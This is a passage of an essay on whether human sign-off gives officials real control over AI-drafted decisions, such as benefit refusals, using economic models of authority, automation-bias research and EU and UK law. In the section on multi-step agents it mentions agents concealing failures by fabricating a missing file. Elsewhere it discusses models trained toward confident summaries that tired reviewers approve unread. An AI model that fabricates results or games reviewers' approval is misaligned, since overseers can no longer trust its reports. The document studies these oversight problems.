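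### Whose right is it?

The argument is also vague about which person should hold the right. The off-switch game avoids this problem by defining U as the value of the act to the person with the switch. But an official who signs refusals is acting for others with a stake in the outcome, including the claimant, the taxpayers who fund her rent and the legislature that set the conditions.

These people may want different things. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that there is no coherent way to derive a measure of social welfare from individuals' own assessments alone, so someone has to make collective judgements about which values to pursue. In a public agency that is mainly the legislature's job, as Simon thought. This reasoning would make lawmakers, or officials who answer to them, the natural holders of a right to change the rules. It provides no particular reason to give that right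 to whoever is handling a case.

In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) model how investment and safety depend on whether a website or its customers decide if AI agents may shop or book travel through customers' accounts. In their model, if the website decides, customers and developers invest less in agents because the website could later block them. If customers decide, developers invest more but take too little care to prevent harm to other people, such as leaks of private data. Zhang and Xu favour a third arrangement, in which the website must admit agents that meet a verifiable safety standard and may refuse the rest. Their simulations use illustrative numbers and don't estimate the effects on any real website.

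The proposed right for customers would let a person authorise an agent to do things that the person may already do, and later withdraw that authorisation. It doesn't depend on approving every purchase. The example also shows that control can be divided, so that one party can start or stop an agent and another can insist on conditions. A benefits office could similarly let the legislature set the threshold, a senior official suspend the program and a caseworker hold back a single letter. Each would have a formal right to decide something, but that alone wouldn't give them real authority, meaning effective control over the outcome.

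If the best person to ask is whoever knows most about U, the office should arguably ask the claimant before it refuses her. She knows whether she still has a job, and nobody loses more if the refusal is wrong. But she would have a reason to want payment even if she weren't eligible, so her answer would be good evidence about her circumstances but shouldn't settle the decision.

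## The argument that reviewers' limits empty the sign-off

Critics of sign-off point out that the reviewer's rationality is bounded too, and that the reviewer is usually the slowest and scarcest part of the system. A caseworker may have the right to hold back any letter but almost never use it because there are too many letters. A rule that sends every decision past one person may therefore leave the program in control and add only a signature. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) works out this logic for bosses and subordinates, separating formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority.

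### A boss with too little time

In their model, a boss and a subordinate choose among at least three projects that look alike until somebody investigates. The boss's best project is worth B to the boss. Doing nothing is worth zero, and some projects are so bad that nobody would pick a project without investigating. The boss has probability E of learning what every project is worth, and the subordinate has probability e.

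An informed boss picks the best project. An uninformed boss accepts whatever the subordinate recommends. The subordinate recommends a personal favourite, which is worth αB to the boss on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how closely their aims agree. Becoming informed costs the boss effort, g(E), which rises more and more steeply. The boss's payoff is

EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E).

In the benefits office, the official is the boss and the program is the subordinate. B is the value of the right decision, and α can cover the program's mistakes as well as any difference in aims. Suppose e = 0.95 and α = 0.9, and the official studies one file in twenty closely enough to know the answer, so E = 0.05. The program's draft then settles 0.95 × 0.95 of the cases, or about 90%, which gives the program real authority over those cases even though it has no formal authority. The official settles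 5%, and in the rest neither has the answer and no letter goes out.

Studying more files would help less than one might expect, because the office would get eαB anyway. When the official becomes informed, the office gets B, a gain of (1 − eα)B. Here eα is 0.855, so the gain is 0.145B. A sensible official keeps reading until the burden of a little more effort equals the gain from it, which is where (1 − eα)B = g′(E).

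Suppose the effort costs 1.45B × E², a figure picked so that the best E in this example is 0.05. The table shows how the best E changes with the program's quality.

| Program | Gain from reading | Best E | Cases the draft settles | Payoff after effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e = 0.5, α = 0.9 | 0.55B | 19% | 41% | 0.50B |
| e = 0.95, α = 0.9 | 0.145B | 5% | 90% | 0.86B |
| e = 0.99, α = 0.99 | 0.02B | 0.7% | 98% | 0.98B |

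As the program improves, the office makes better decisions even though the official reads less. Rubber-stamping can therefore be reasonable for a busy person, and an office can't fix it by hiring more conscientious people. The table is also a problem for the critics, because an office whose reviewer hardly reads anything isn't necessarily making worse decisions.

Each file gets even less reading when the queue is longer. With m identical subordinates, the condition becomes (1 − eα)B = g′(mE), so total reading, mE, stays the same and doubling the queue halves the reading each file gets. Aghion and Tirole think firms should accept some of this overload, because subordinates work harder on their proposals when the boss is less likely to overrule them. A program doesn't work harder for that reason, so an office that overloads its reviewers loses control without gaining that benefit.

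Deadlines have a similar effect. Suppose the program drafts an award of support that will last 30 days and that the office can't backdate. The best decision is worth B a day and the draft is worth 0.9B. Each day of checking has a 20% chance of revealing the best decision. Waiting a day loses 0.9B and gains about 0.2 × 0.1B × 30 = 0.6B, so the official should sign at once. If the award lasted 90 days, the gain would be about 1.8B and the official should check first.

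"Reasonable" here means reasonable for whoever a mistake harms, and an official who signs a wrongful refusal doesn't lose their own home. If the official feels only a tenth of B, their best choice falls from one file in twenty to one in two hundred. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) likewise argues that when programmers approve code written by AI and the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, shallow review becomes rational even for those who mean to be careful.

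### Advice that is right on average

The argument assumes that α is positive, so that following the program blindly is better on average than doing nothing. This is often a fair assumption for ordinary software. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that an artificial agent, unlike an employee, does not want leisure or perks. Its decisions diverge from what the office wants because its instructions are incomplete and it may act on information the office never sees and would have rejected.

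But a high average can include a few very harmful drafts. An α of 0.9 could mean that 98 drafts in 100 are worth B each and the other two are worth −4B each. As in the off-switch game, an official who could recognise and stop the harmful drafts would do better than one who signs everything.

Aghion and Tirole mention a way to do this without studying the file. If the subordinate's information is "hard", meaning others can easily verify it, an uninformed boss can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate produces evidence that rules out the worst project. An official could likewise decline to sign any refusal that doesn't come with the payslip it relies on. That gives some real authority to a person who has read almost nothing, but a fluent explanation from the program would not be enough, because the official can't easily verify it.

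If the program's aims conflict with the office's, α may be negative, in which case an official should block every draft they haven't checked. The payoff becomes EB − g(E), and the gain from reading rises from 0.145B to B. With g unchanged, the official would check about a third of the files and block the rest. Sign-off can therefore contain such a program, but blocking that many files would bring most offices to a standstill.

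According to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), most present-day agents can act in ways their users don't want but arguably have no hidden agenda. The paper predicts that this will change as agents begin to act for many parties whose objectives are unknown. A long run of good drafts shows a high α only if the program would behave the same way in the cases that matter most.

### Why reliability makes people inattentive

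Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapt the model so that the human is the one who may or may not make an effort. E is now the chance that the AI finds the right answer, and the human works less as E rises. They call this the temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel".

In one version of their model, where the two sides have the same aims, the AI is right with probability E and the human finds the answer with probability 1 − E. The chance that at least one of them finds it is E + (1 − E)². This is 100% with no AI, 75% with an AI that is right half the time, and 91% with one that is right nine times in ten. An organisation might therefore prefer a worse AI, or none. This version is generous to people because it assumes that someone working alone always finds the answer, and it also assumes that the organisation gains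 nothing from the effort they save. But it shows how a better AI can make the pair less likely to find the answer.

Their model also gives a reason for sign-off, because a person who holds the final decision, and would dislike what the AI might choose, has more reason to stay informed. Suppose the AI finds its answer 90% of the time, and its choice is worth half as much to the human as the human's own. The human finds the answer 55% of the time when they have the final say, and 10% of the time when the AI has it. Formal authority can therefore affect how hard people look for an answer, even if they rarely overrule the AI.

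An organisation could try paying reviewers to stay attentive. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises steeply as AI errors become rarer. In a made-up example, an official values the effort of reading a file carefully at £2, and the office pays a bonus for each correct decision. If the program is wrong once in 20 files, an official who reads nothing still collects the bonus 95% of the time, so reading is worthwhile only if the bonus is at least £2/0.05, or £40 a file. If the program is wrong once in 1,000 files, the bonus has to be at least £2,000.

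Machines may respond to rare errors in much the same way. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed drafts by a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5. Reviewers told the true error rate checked more when errors were more common, and at a 2% rate, three in four checked nothing. The experiment doesn't measure human behaviour, but it suggests that boredom isn't needed to explain why a reviewer stops checking.

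Rarer errors don't guarantee less harm either, because cheap automation also increases the number of decisions. In *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a review agency receives three times as many applications while better screening halves its error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half. *Queue & AI* (2026) adds that each minute spent on one draft delays all the work waiting behind it, so reviewers under a heavy load are more selective about which drafts they check. That is sensible if a quick look reveals which drafts are risky, but a quick look won't reveal the misread payslip.

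### Control over what the reviewer sees

In practice, the program also selects what the official sees, though the argument so far has assumed that the official is free to investigate anything. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even though managers still sign. A satisficing official is especially easy to steer, because the program determines which option comes first.

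Careful reasoning doesn't protect the official completely. Park draws on a 2011 result by the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow about how someone can influence a rational person's decision by designing the information that person receives. Suppose 30 of every 100 claimants are ineligible, and an official refuses a claim only if the claimant is at least as likely to be ineligible as eligible. With no further information, the official refuses nobody.

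A vendor that profits from refusals then supplies a program that marks all 30 ineligible claimants "doubtful", along with 30 of the 70 who are eligible. Each marked claimant now has a 50% chance of being ineligible, so the official refuses all 60. Half of these refusals are wrong, even though the official knows how the label works and has reasoned correctly. The official could discover this by opening the files, but the label was meant to make that unnecessary.

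This can happen without anyone intending it. Park compared versions of Meta's Llama model before and after the training that fits a model to its vendor's values. The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation, even when circumstances justified a change. The training also changed how much weight the model gave to different stakeholders. An office that buys such a system delegates to a program whose limits the vendor has already set, which Park calls "stacked delegation". An official might therefore never see an option that the office would have preferred.

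In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate whose aims differ enough from the boss's will withhold information that would make it easier to overrule them. A program has no such motive, but its training can have a similar effect. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn of a feedback loop in which tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly and developers treat those approvals as signs of success. The next version then produces simpler, more confident summaries that are easier to approve without reading. They present this as a risk that follows from how developers train models, not as something they have measured in an office.

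### What a single approval can change

Even an attentive official can't do much with a button that only approves or stops. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses the theory of computation to classify how much a person can affect a result. It treats the program as a machine that sometimes pauses to consult an "oracle", a source of answers outside the program, which in this case is the person. A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible outputs. The option to stop the machine with no output doesn't count.

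They distinguish three arrangements:

- **Trivial monitoring:** the machine asks no real query, so the person can only let it finish or stop it. A route planner that offers a driver one route to accept or reject works this way.
- **Endpoint action:** the machine asks exactly one real query, at the end, and the answer is the output. The planner offers several routes and the driver picks one.
- **Involved interaction:** the machine asks several real queries, possibly with no fixed limit, and uses each answer in what it does next. The planner asks when the driver must arrive and what they need to bring, and may end up suggesting the train.

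An official who may only sign a refusal or leave it in the queue is doing trivial monitoring. If the screen also lets the official grant the claim or ask for payslips, this becomes endpoint action. It can become trivial monitoring again if the official always accepts the draft. Chiodo and colleagues cite SCHUFA, a company that supplied credit scores to banks. The banks formally made the lending decisions, but relied on the scores so heavily that in 2023 the European Union's Court of Justice treated the scoring itself as an automated decision.

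The word "trivial" describes the person's influence on the computation, not the value of having them there. The person in the off-switch game can only allow an act or stop it, so that is trivial monitoring too, yet a well-informed person more than doubled the value of the outcome. Chiodo and colleagues themselves call stopping a crucial safety role. The classification is more useful for identifying what a signature can't do. An official who can only stop a letter can't correct the misread income and send the right one.

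Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction, partly because people handle a series of small questions better than one very long list of options. Twenty yes-or-no questions can distinguish among 2<sup>20</sup> possibilities, about a million, which is more than any official could read as a list. But each question uses some of the official's scarce attention. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that many small exchanges can hide superficial engagement, so an official with four minutes may click through twenty questions as readily as one.

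### Agents that take many steps

A system that drafts a letter gives the reviewer one thing to check, but an AI agent may search records, email an employer, update a database and write the letter, with each step depending on the ones before. If every step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, a chain of 40 steps is free of error only 67% of the time. The reviewer may see a tidy final result that depends on a mistake made in the third step.

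Asking for approval at each step replaces one hard judgement with many interruptions. Mitchell and colleagues call the result "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. To do this properly, a reviewer would have to follow the agent's plan, the tools it used, what those tools returned and how the plan changed, often faster than anyone can read. Experienced programmers cope by assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes. That assumption isn't always safe, because agents sometimes conceal failures, for example by fabricating a file they couldn't find.

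A signature on the final letter also comes too late to prevent some of the agent's steps. If the agent has already asked an employer about a claimant's wages, the employer knows she has applied for benefits, whatever the official decides about the letter.

The volume of work to review can be large. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a report that a system at the payments company Stripe produces more than 1,300 sets of code changes a week, which people still review. At 15 minutes each, the reviews would take 325 hours, the full working week of about eight people. The figure doesn't measure how closely anyone at Stripe reads the changes. There is also little evidence yet about reviewing long chains of actions, since nearly all the research on human oversight predates agents of this kind.

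### Skills that fade without practice

Reviewers may also get worse at the job. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983). Designers automate what they can and leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. People keep a skill by using it, but operators who only watch get little practice. When the machine fails, something unusual has probably happened, so operators need more skill than average, even though lack of practice has left them with less.

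Without practice, people lose knowledge as well as manual skill. They recall most easily what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge noted a concern that the first automated plants relied on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later supervisors would never have that experience. A benefits office could have the same problem ten years after its officials stopped deciding claims themselves.

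She also thought monitoring could be "an impossible task". If a computer decides faster than a person and takes more into account, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure attention either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most investment in training.

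Later writers have applied this to AI. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* describes a hypothetical lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI and gradually loses the ability to notice when someone has left out a clause for strategic reasons. Mitchell and colleagues summarize the problem as "oversight degrades the overseer". Some of the evidence they cite is indirect, such as reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which doesn't measure how well anyone reviews a decision.

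In Aghion and Tirole's terms, losing skill raises the cost of the effort needed to become informed. If that cost doubles in the benefits example, the best E falls from 5% to 2.5%. The official then practises even less, which may raise the cost again.

Still, a benefits office is an easier setting than a control room. Bainbridge's operators might have had seconds to respond, while a letter can usually wait an hour. She observed that people working without time pressure "can be impressive problem solvers". Knowledge can fade in the office too, but much of the difficulty of taking over a running process doesn't apply there.

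### What better design could change

Defenders of sign-off can accept most of this and reply that it describes badly designed jobs. The model partly supports this reply. Suppose the draft puts the crucial figure next to the scanned payslip, so that becoming informed takes a tenth as much effort. The best E in the benefits example then rises from 5% to 50%, with the same official and the same program. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes experiments in which people engaged more when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more noticeable.

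Chiodo and colleagues also attribute many failures blamed on human error to the way an organisation fitted the person into the system. When Notre-Dame cathedral caught fire in 2019, the detection system sent the monitoring office a message that didn't specify exactly where the fire was. The employee on duty was on his third day in the job. He sent a guard, who climbed to the attic of the wrong building, and more than half an hour passed before anyone called the fire brigade. A message with the right location would have helped more than a more rational guard.

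Mitchell and colleagues propose several remedies, including limits on long sessions, regular practice without the AI, and reviewers who don't benefit from approving its output. They also suggest having reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's. This should prevent the AI's view from anchoring their judgement, but reviewers then have to work through the whole file, so the AI saves them little or no reading. Bainbridge described a study in which computer assistance made performance worse because operators made the decisions anyway and also had to check the computer.

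They also propose planting known errors in the drafts, which could solve the problem of paying for attention. If one file in 20 contains a planted error and the office pays £40 for each one caught, a careful reader earns an average of £2 a file, enough to cover the £2 of effort, however rare the program's own errors are. The office would have to remove the planted errors before any letter goes out, and officials may become good at finding only the kinds of error it plants. Bainbridge warned against deliberately making a computer fail more often to keep people alert, because operators would stop trusting it.

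Most of these remedies cost money, and an office that bought the program to save money may not want to pay for them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that as automation gets cheaper and human checking doesn't, organisations come under pressure to use the output unverified. The defenders have shown that sign-off can involve real scrutiny, but a rule that requires only a signature gives an office no reason to pay for that scrutiny.

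Defenders of sign-off also reply that a reviewer who seldom intervenes may still have an effect. Aghion and Tirole caution against measuring real authority by how often a boss overrules subordinates, because subordinates don't propose what they expect the boss to reject. They also distinguish rubber-stamping from a boss's deliberate choice to let small matters pass and save intervention for important ones.

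Suppose a vendor gains £1 whenever a slanted draft gets through and pays a penalty whenever an official finds one. If officials study 5% of files, slanting is profitable only if 0.95 × £1 is more than 0.05 times the penalty, so any penalty above £19 stops it. The officials then find nothing wrong and seem to be wasting their time, but the slanted drafts would return if they stopped checking.

Deterrence works only on people who expect to be caught and would mind. That may include the vendor, or staff who adjust the program's settings, but it can't stop a scanner from misreading a payslip. Deterrence also requires officials to study at least some files, and a low rate of intervention doesn't show whether they do. An office could find out with its planted errors, since officials who study one file in twenty should catch about one in twenty of the errors, and those who only sign will catch none.

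## The argument that sign-off is about responsibility, whoever reasons better

The arguments so far mostly treat a signature as a way to improve decisions, so they depend on how well reviewers judge. Some defenders of sign-off think a person should decide whether a woman gets help with her rent even if the program would decide more accurately, because a program can't answer for what happens to her.

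### Someone to answer, explain and hold the power

One version of this view is that if a refusal is wrong, somebody should have to explain it, correct it and perhaps face a penalty, and that it makes no sense to demand these things of a program. Philosophers worry about a "responsibility gap", in which a machine causes harm that its makers couldn't predict and its users couldn't control, so nobody seems responsible.

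*Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) describes a remedy from the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. A system should respond to the reasons that matter to people, and others should be able to trace its behaviour to someone who understands their own role and can bear responsibility for the consequences. That person might be the official who signed the letter or, just as easily, the manager who chose the cut-off.

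Another version of the argument is that the office owes the claimant reasons from a person. A program can print "income above the threshold" just as an official can, but an official can also listen to the claimant's reply. If she explains that she lost her job last week, the official may see that the stated reason no longer applies and change the decision. This is a good argument for giving her someone to talk to, but a weaker one for requiring a signature, because an official can sign the refusal before she knows about it.

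A third version is about legitimate power. A legislature authorizes particular office-holders to refuse benefits, and a program isn't one of them. But a legislature can change this. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 allows benefit decisions to be made by "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". An officer answers for the computer, but nobody has to approve each decision.

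Insisting on a human decision-maker can also hurt the person it is meant to protect. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian appeal court considered a computer-generated letter that seemed to release a taxpayer from paying some interest. Two of the three judges held that the letter was not a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of making one. The taxpayer therefore couldn't rely on it.

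Pope Leo XIV (2026) made a religious form of the argument in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, an address at the Vatican on 30 October. He objected to proposals to give AI systems rights or legal personality because he thought this could obscure human responsibility and leave people who suffer harm confronting a faceless entity. He also said that decisions about human life, liberty and the use of force must always remain under effective, informed and responsible human control. He warned that an authority risks reducing a person to a piece of data when it puts them on a list of suspects or in a border-control database.

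The Pope, quoting his encyclical *Magnifica humanitas*, said that AI systems have no body, feel neither joy nor pain, and don't know from the inside what responsibility means. Like Weizenbaum's objection to computer verdicts, this point would apply even to a program that never made a mistake.

The Pope's list of decisions is short and doesn't obviously include rent support. He also didn't ask for a signature on each decision. According to the Associated Press's *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026), he thought the most urgent task was to find international institutions that could put ethical principles into practice. He wanted independent supervision, and ways for people to examine decisions about AI, challenge them and get remedies for harm.

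### What the law requires

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises them and provides suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

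An office can avoid Article 22's restriction on solely automated decisions by giving an official a real part in each one, so the article encourages sign-off without requiring it. Signing without real involvement isn't enough, as the case over banks' reliance on SCHUFA's credit scores showed. The restriction's stated ground is the right of the person affected. Under the law's preamble, organisations should also reduce the risk of errors, but someone can invoke Article 22 without showing that a human would have decided better.

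Article 14 of the EU's AI Act justifies human oversight by better outcomes rather than by responsibility. Its stated aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so respect for rights counts as part of a better outcome. The Article requires the makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or stop its output where appropriate. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits.

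Article 14 comes close to requiring sign-off in only one case. When a system identifies someone from a distance by their face or another physical feature, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

These rules don't apply yet. Lawmakers amended the Act in 2026, partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for listed uses, including benefits. The date for AI built into regulated products is 2 August 2028.

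Britain has moved further from sign-off. Organisations may now make many more significant decisions without "meaningful human involvement", although stricter rules remain for sensitive data such as health records. Under Article 22C of the UK GDPR, in force since February 2026, they must tell the person about such a decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. The stated purpose of these safeguards is to protect the person's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests.

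| Rule | When a person takes part | Stated ground |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Before the decision, or afterwards on request under the contract and consent exceptions | Rights of the person affected |
| AI Act, Article 14 | While the system is in use, with power to override or stop it | Better outcomes, including fewer violations of rights |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | After the decision, if the person affected asks | Rights of the person affected |

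None of the three requires an official to sign every rent refusal. Article 22C lets the claimant call for human intervention, so the arrangement is an appeal and, as with other appeals, she may learn of it too late.

### Why a person's presence is not enough

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights considered these protections in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published in September 2026. In a passage Crick quotes, the committee wrote that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" for meaningful involvement. The reviewer of an automated outcome should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output.

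That standard is hard to meet for an official who starts from the program's draft. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer must be allowed to act on their own judgement and be able to do so in the time available. An informed and independent official who spots a wrongful refusal at five o'clock may still be unable to stop it if they need a manager's consent by half past.

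*UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee also wanted organisations to disclose their use of AI systems with significant effects and to explain clearly what the systems are for. A claimant who doesn't know that a program drafted her refusal has no reason to ask whether anyone checked the draft. The proposals are not law, and the government made no commitments by its deadline for responding, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

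The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists twelve mistaken assumptions about human oversight. The two about the technology are that a system will operate only in the conditions its designers expected and that it will hand unusual cases to a person.

Seven of the assumptions are about how people and systems work together. Organisations assume that automation doesn't influence human judgement, that a decision isn't automated if someone supervises it, and that the supervisor has the authority to overrule the system. They also assume that a person and a machine do better together, that the person has the right controls to intervene, that explanations improve oversight, and that oversight can make up for a faulty system. The remaining three are that supervisors know what to do, are able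 to do it and have suitable intentions.

Some of these assumptions failed together in Poland, where public employment offices used a program between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories that determined their level of support. Advisers had the formal right to change a person's category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. In those offices, an adviser could have recognised a mistake and still been unable to correct it.

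The assumption about intentions failed in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019. The scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and issued debt notices when the figures differed. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without reviewing them properly because their targets rewarded volume. According to the EDPS, the staff had the power to override the system and understood it well enough to do so, but management had given them a different goal. Giving the reviewers more power would not have solved that problem.

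The EDPS takes its standard for effective oversight from a 2024 study by Sterz and colleagues. Under this standard, reviewers need a way to intervene, the relevant information, the freedom to overrule the system and intentions that suit the role. The EDPS calls oversight "meaningful" if it improves the quality of decisions, so even an authority concerned with rights judges the reviewer largely by results. A defender of the responsibility argument needn't accept that definition, but still needs most of the same conditions, because a person who takes responsibility for judging a claim must actually have judged it.

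### Signatures that protect the system

The policy scholar Ben Green thinks rules requiring human oversight can do harm even when they are well-intentioned. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that they often ask people to do things the evidence suggests they can't do reliably. He also argued that the promise of oversight makes flawed or controversial systems look acceptable. If critics complain that a program is unreliable, an agency can point to the officials who approve its output, then deploy it without fixing it.

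Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. A small benefits office may lack the staff to gather that evidence. But the requirement avoids treating sign-off as a reason to trust the program before anyone has checked what effect sign-off has.

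A defender of sign-off could reply that people misuse every safeguard, and that an empty review is a reason to improve the review. This is a fair reply to the claim that oversight never works, but it doesn't fully answer Green, because an agency gets the political benefit of a signature as soon as it announces the rule, whether or not it later pays for a proper review.

Requiring a signature can also put the blame on the wrong person. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies technology, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the people inside. When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the blame despite having had little control over what happened, and so shield the technology and the organisation behind it.

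One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the pilots suddenly had to fly manually. The EDPS attributes their failure partly to poor training and reliance on automation. Calling this "pilot error" leaves out the people who designed the controls and decided how much practice pilots would get. In a benefits office, a manager could likewise blame a misread payslip on the official whose name is on the letter.

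Operators are sometimes partly to blame. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was watching a television show on a phone. Investigators found that the distraction kept the driver from acting in time, but they also faulted Uber's system for doing too little to ensure that drivers paid attention. Prosecutors charged the driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but not Uber. The driver had a duty and the means to carry it out, and so deserved some of the blame. Elish's idea is a reason to ask who else could have prevented the death.

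The threat of blame doesn't necessarily make reviewers more willing to overrule a program. An official who wrongly overrules it has to explain a personal choice, while one who signs off can point to the program. In an opinion column, *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, McClune (2026) complains that the Act calls for a person who can override a system, but the systems penalise that person.

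### Measuring a person's share

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, offer a way to calculate how much of a joint decision comes from the person. Let Y be the system's output and X what the person does. The uncertainty about X is its entropy, H(X), which is 1 bit if the person grants and refuses equally often. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once someone knows the system's output. The person's share of causal responsibility is

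H(X|Y) / H(X).

The share is 0 if the official always signs the draft, because knowing the draft then removes all uncertainty about what the official will do, and 1 if the official's choice is unrelated to the draft. Suppose half the drafts are grants and half are refusals, and the official departs from each kind equally often.

| Drafts the official changes | Official's share |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
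| 1 in 100 | 8% |
| 1 in 20 | 29% |
| 1 in 5 | 72% |

In two laboratory experiments, the measure closely tracked both what people contributed and how responsible they felt. Douer and Meyer conclude that when a system is much better at a task than the person, the person's share will be small even if the organisation formally gives them a major role. An office that makes the official fully answerable for letters they hardly influence creates the mismatch Elish describes.

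The formula measures an official's influence, though, not their care or the merit of their decisions. An official who ignores the draft and tosses a coin gets 100%, while one who studies every file and agrees each time because the program is right gets 0%, even though most people would think the second official had taken full responsibility. A low share is therefore a reason to find out how the official works, but it doesn't by itself show that the sign-off is a mere formality.

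### Accountability without a person in each decision

Alexander (2026) reports in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, consider retaining overall accountability more important than keeping a human in the loop.

For example, British banking rules have made named senior managers answer for particular parts of a bank's business since 2016. If the bank breaks a rule in one of those areas, regulators can act against the manager for not taking the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. The manager answers for the choice of system, the tests it passed and how quickly the bank responded to complaints, all of which a senior manager can influence, but doesn't approve each loan.

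Under such a scheme, a benefits office would name the official who answers for its program. Someone would then be answerable, and the pressure would fall on the person able to change the cut-off or give caseworkers more time. The Joint Committee on Human Rights argues for a similar principle for technology companies. It complains that they are too free to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, and wants responsibility to lie with those best able to prevent harm.

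Overall accountability doesn't give a claimant someone who knows her case. A manager who answers for 100,000 refusals can explain the policy but not why the office ignored this claimant's redundancy letter. If the office owes her an explanation from a person, it must also have someone who will open her file when she asks.

### Raz's test of legitimate authority

The philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a test of legitimacy that might favour the program. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that the normal way to justify authority is to show that people will act better on the reasons they already have if they follow its directives than if they decide for themselves. The official already has good reason to pay people who qualify and refuse those who don't. If the official does this more reliably by treating the program's drafts as binding, the drafts pass the test.

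Simon and Raz both think that accepting authority involves setting one's own judgement aside, and Raz's test for when people should accept it helps to explain why. In the earlier example, the program gets five decisions in every hundred wrong, and the official would get eight wrong alone. If the official works out each case independently and overrules the program whenever they disagree, the office always ends up with the official's answer, and so with eight mistakes. To get down to five, the official has to follow the program's drafts even when they seem wrong.

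But Raz thought authority could be legitimate on some matters but not others. Suppose ten of the hundred claimants have just lost their jobs. The program gets three of these cases wrong and the official only one. In the other ninety, the program gets two wrong and the official seven. So the program passes the test only for the ninety. An official who follows it for those and decides the ten alone makes three mistakes in total. The program's better average therefore doesn't justify giving it authority over every case.

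In an essay published in 2006, Raz added that authority is legitimate only where getting the right answer matters more than deciding for oneself. A program might choose a better career for someone than they would, but that doesn't entitle it to choose. This limit protects the claimant's decisions about her own life, but it gives little support to the official's claim to decide, because the official has no similar interest in deciding a stranger's rent claim unaided. Citizens might say that governing themselves matters more than having the best possible rules, but that is a reason to keep lawmakers setting the threshold.

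Another limit concerns what can have authority. In *Authority, Law and Morality* (1985), Raz held that a directive can be authoritative only if it is someone's view of how people ought to behave, or its issuers at least present it as one. It is debatable whether a program has views. An official could solve this by signing the draft to adopt it as the office's view, but a law that makes an officer responsible for everything the program issues could also solve it.

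Stephen Darwall, another philosopher, objects that giving better guidance doesn't by itself create a right to be obeyed. This seems correct, for the same reason that the chess grandmaster may not move the beginners' pieces. A program's accuracy may give the official an excellent reason to follow the draft, but the right to refuse the claim has to come from the law.

### What a person can fairly answer for

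It is unfair to blame reviewers for a decision they had no real chance to judge, so their limits matter even to the responsibility argument, which was supposed to work whoever reasons better. The Pope's phrase already includes the condition that reviewers have that chance, since he asked for control that is informed as well as human.

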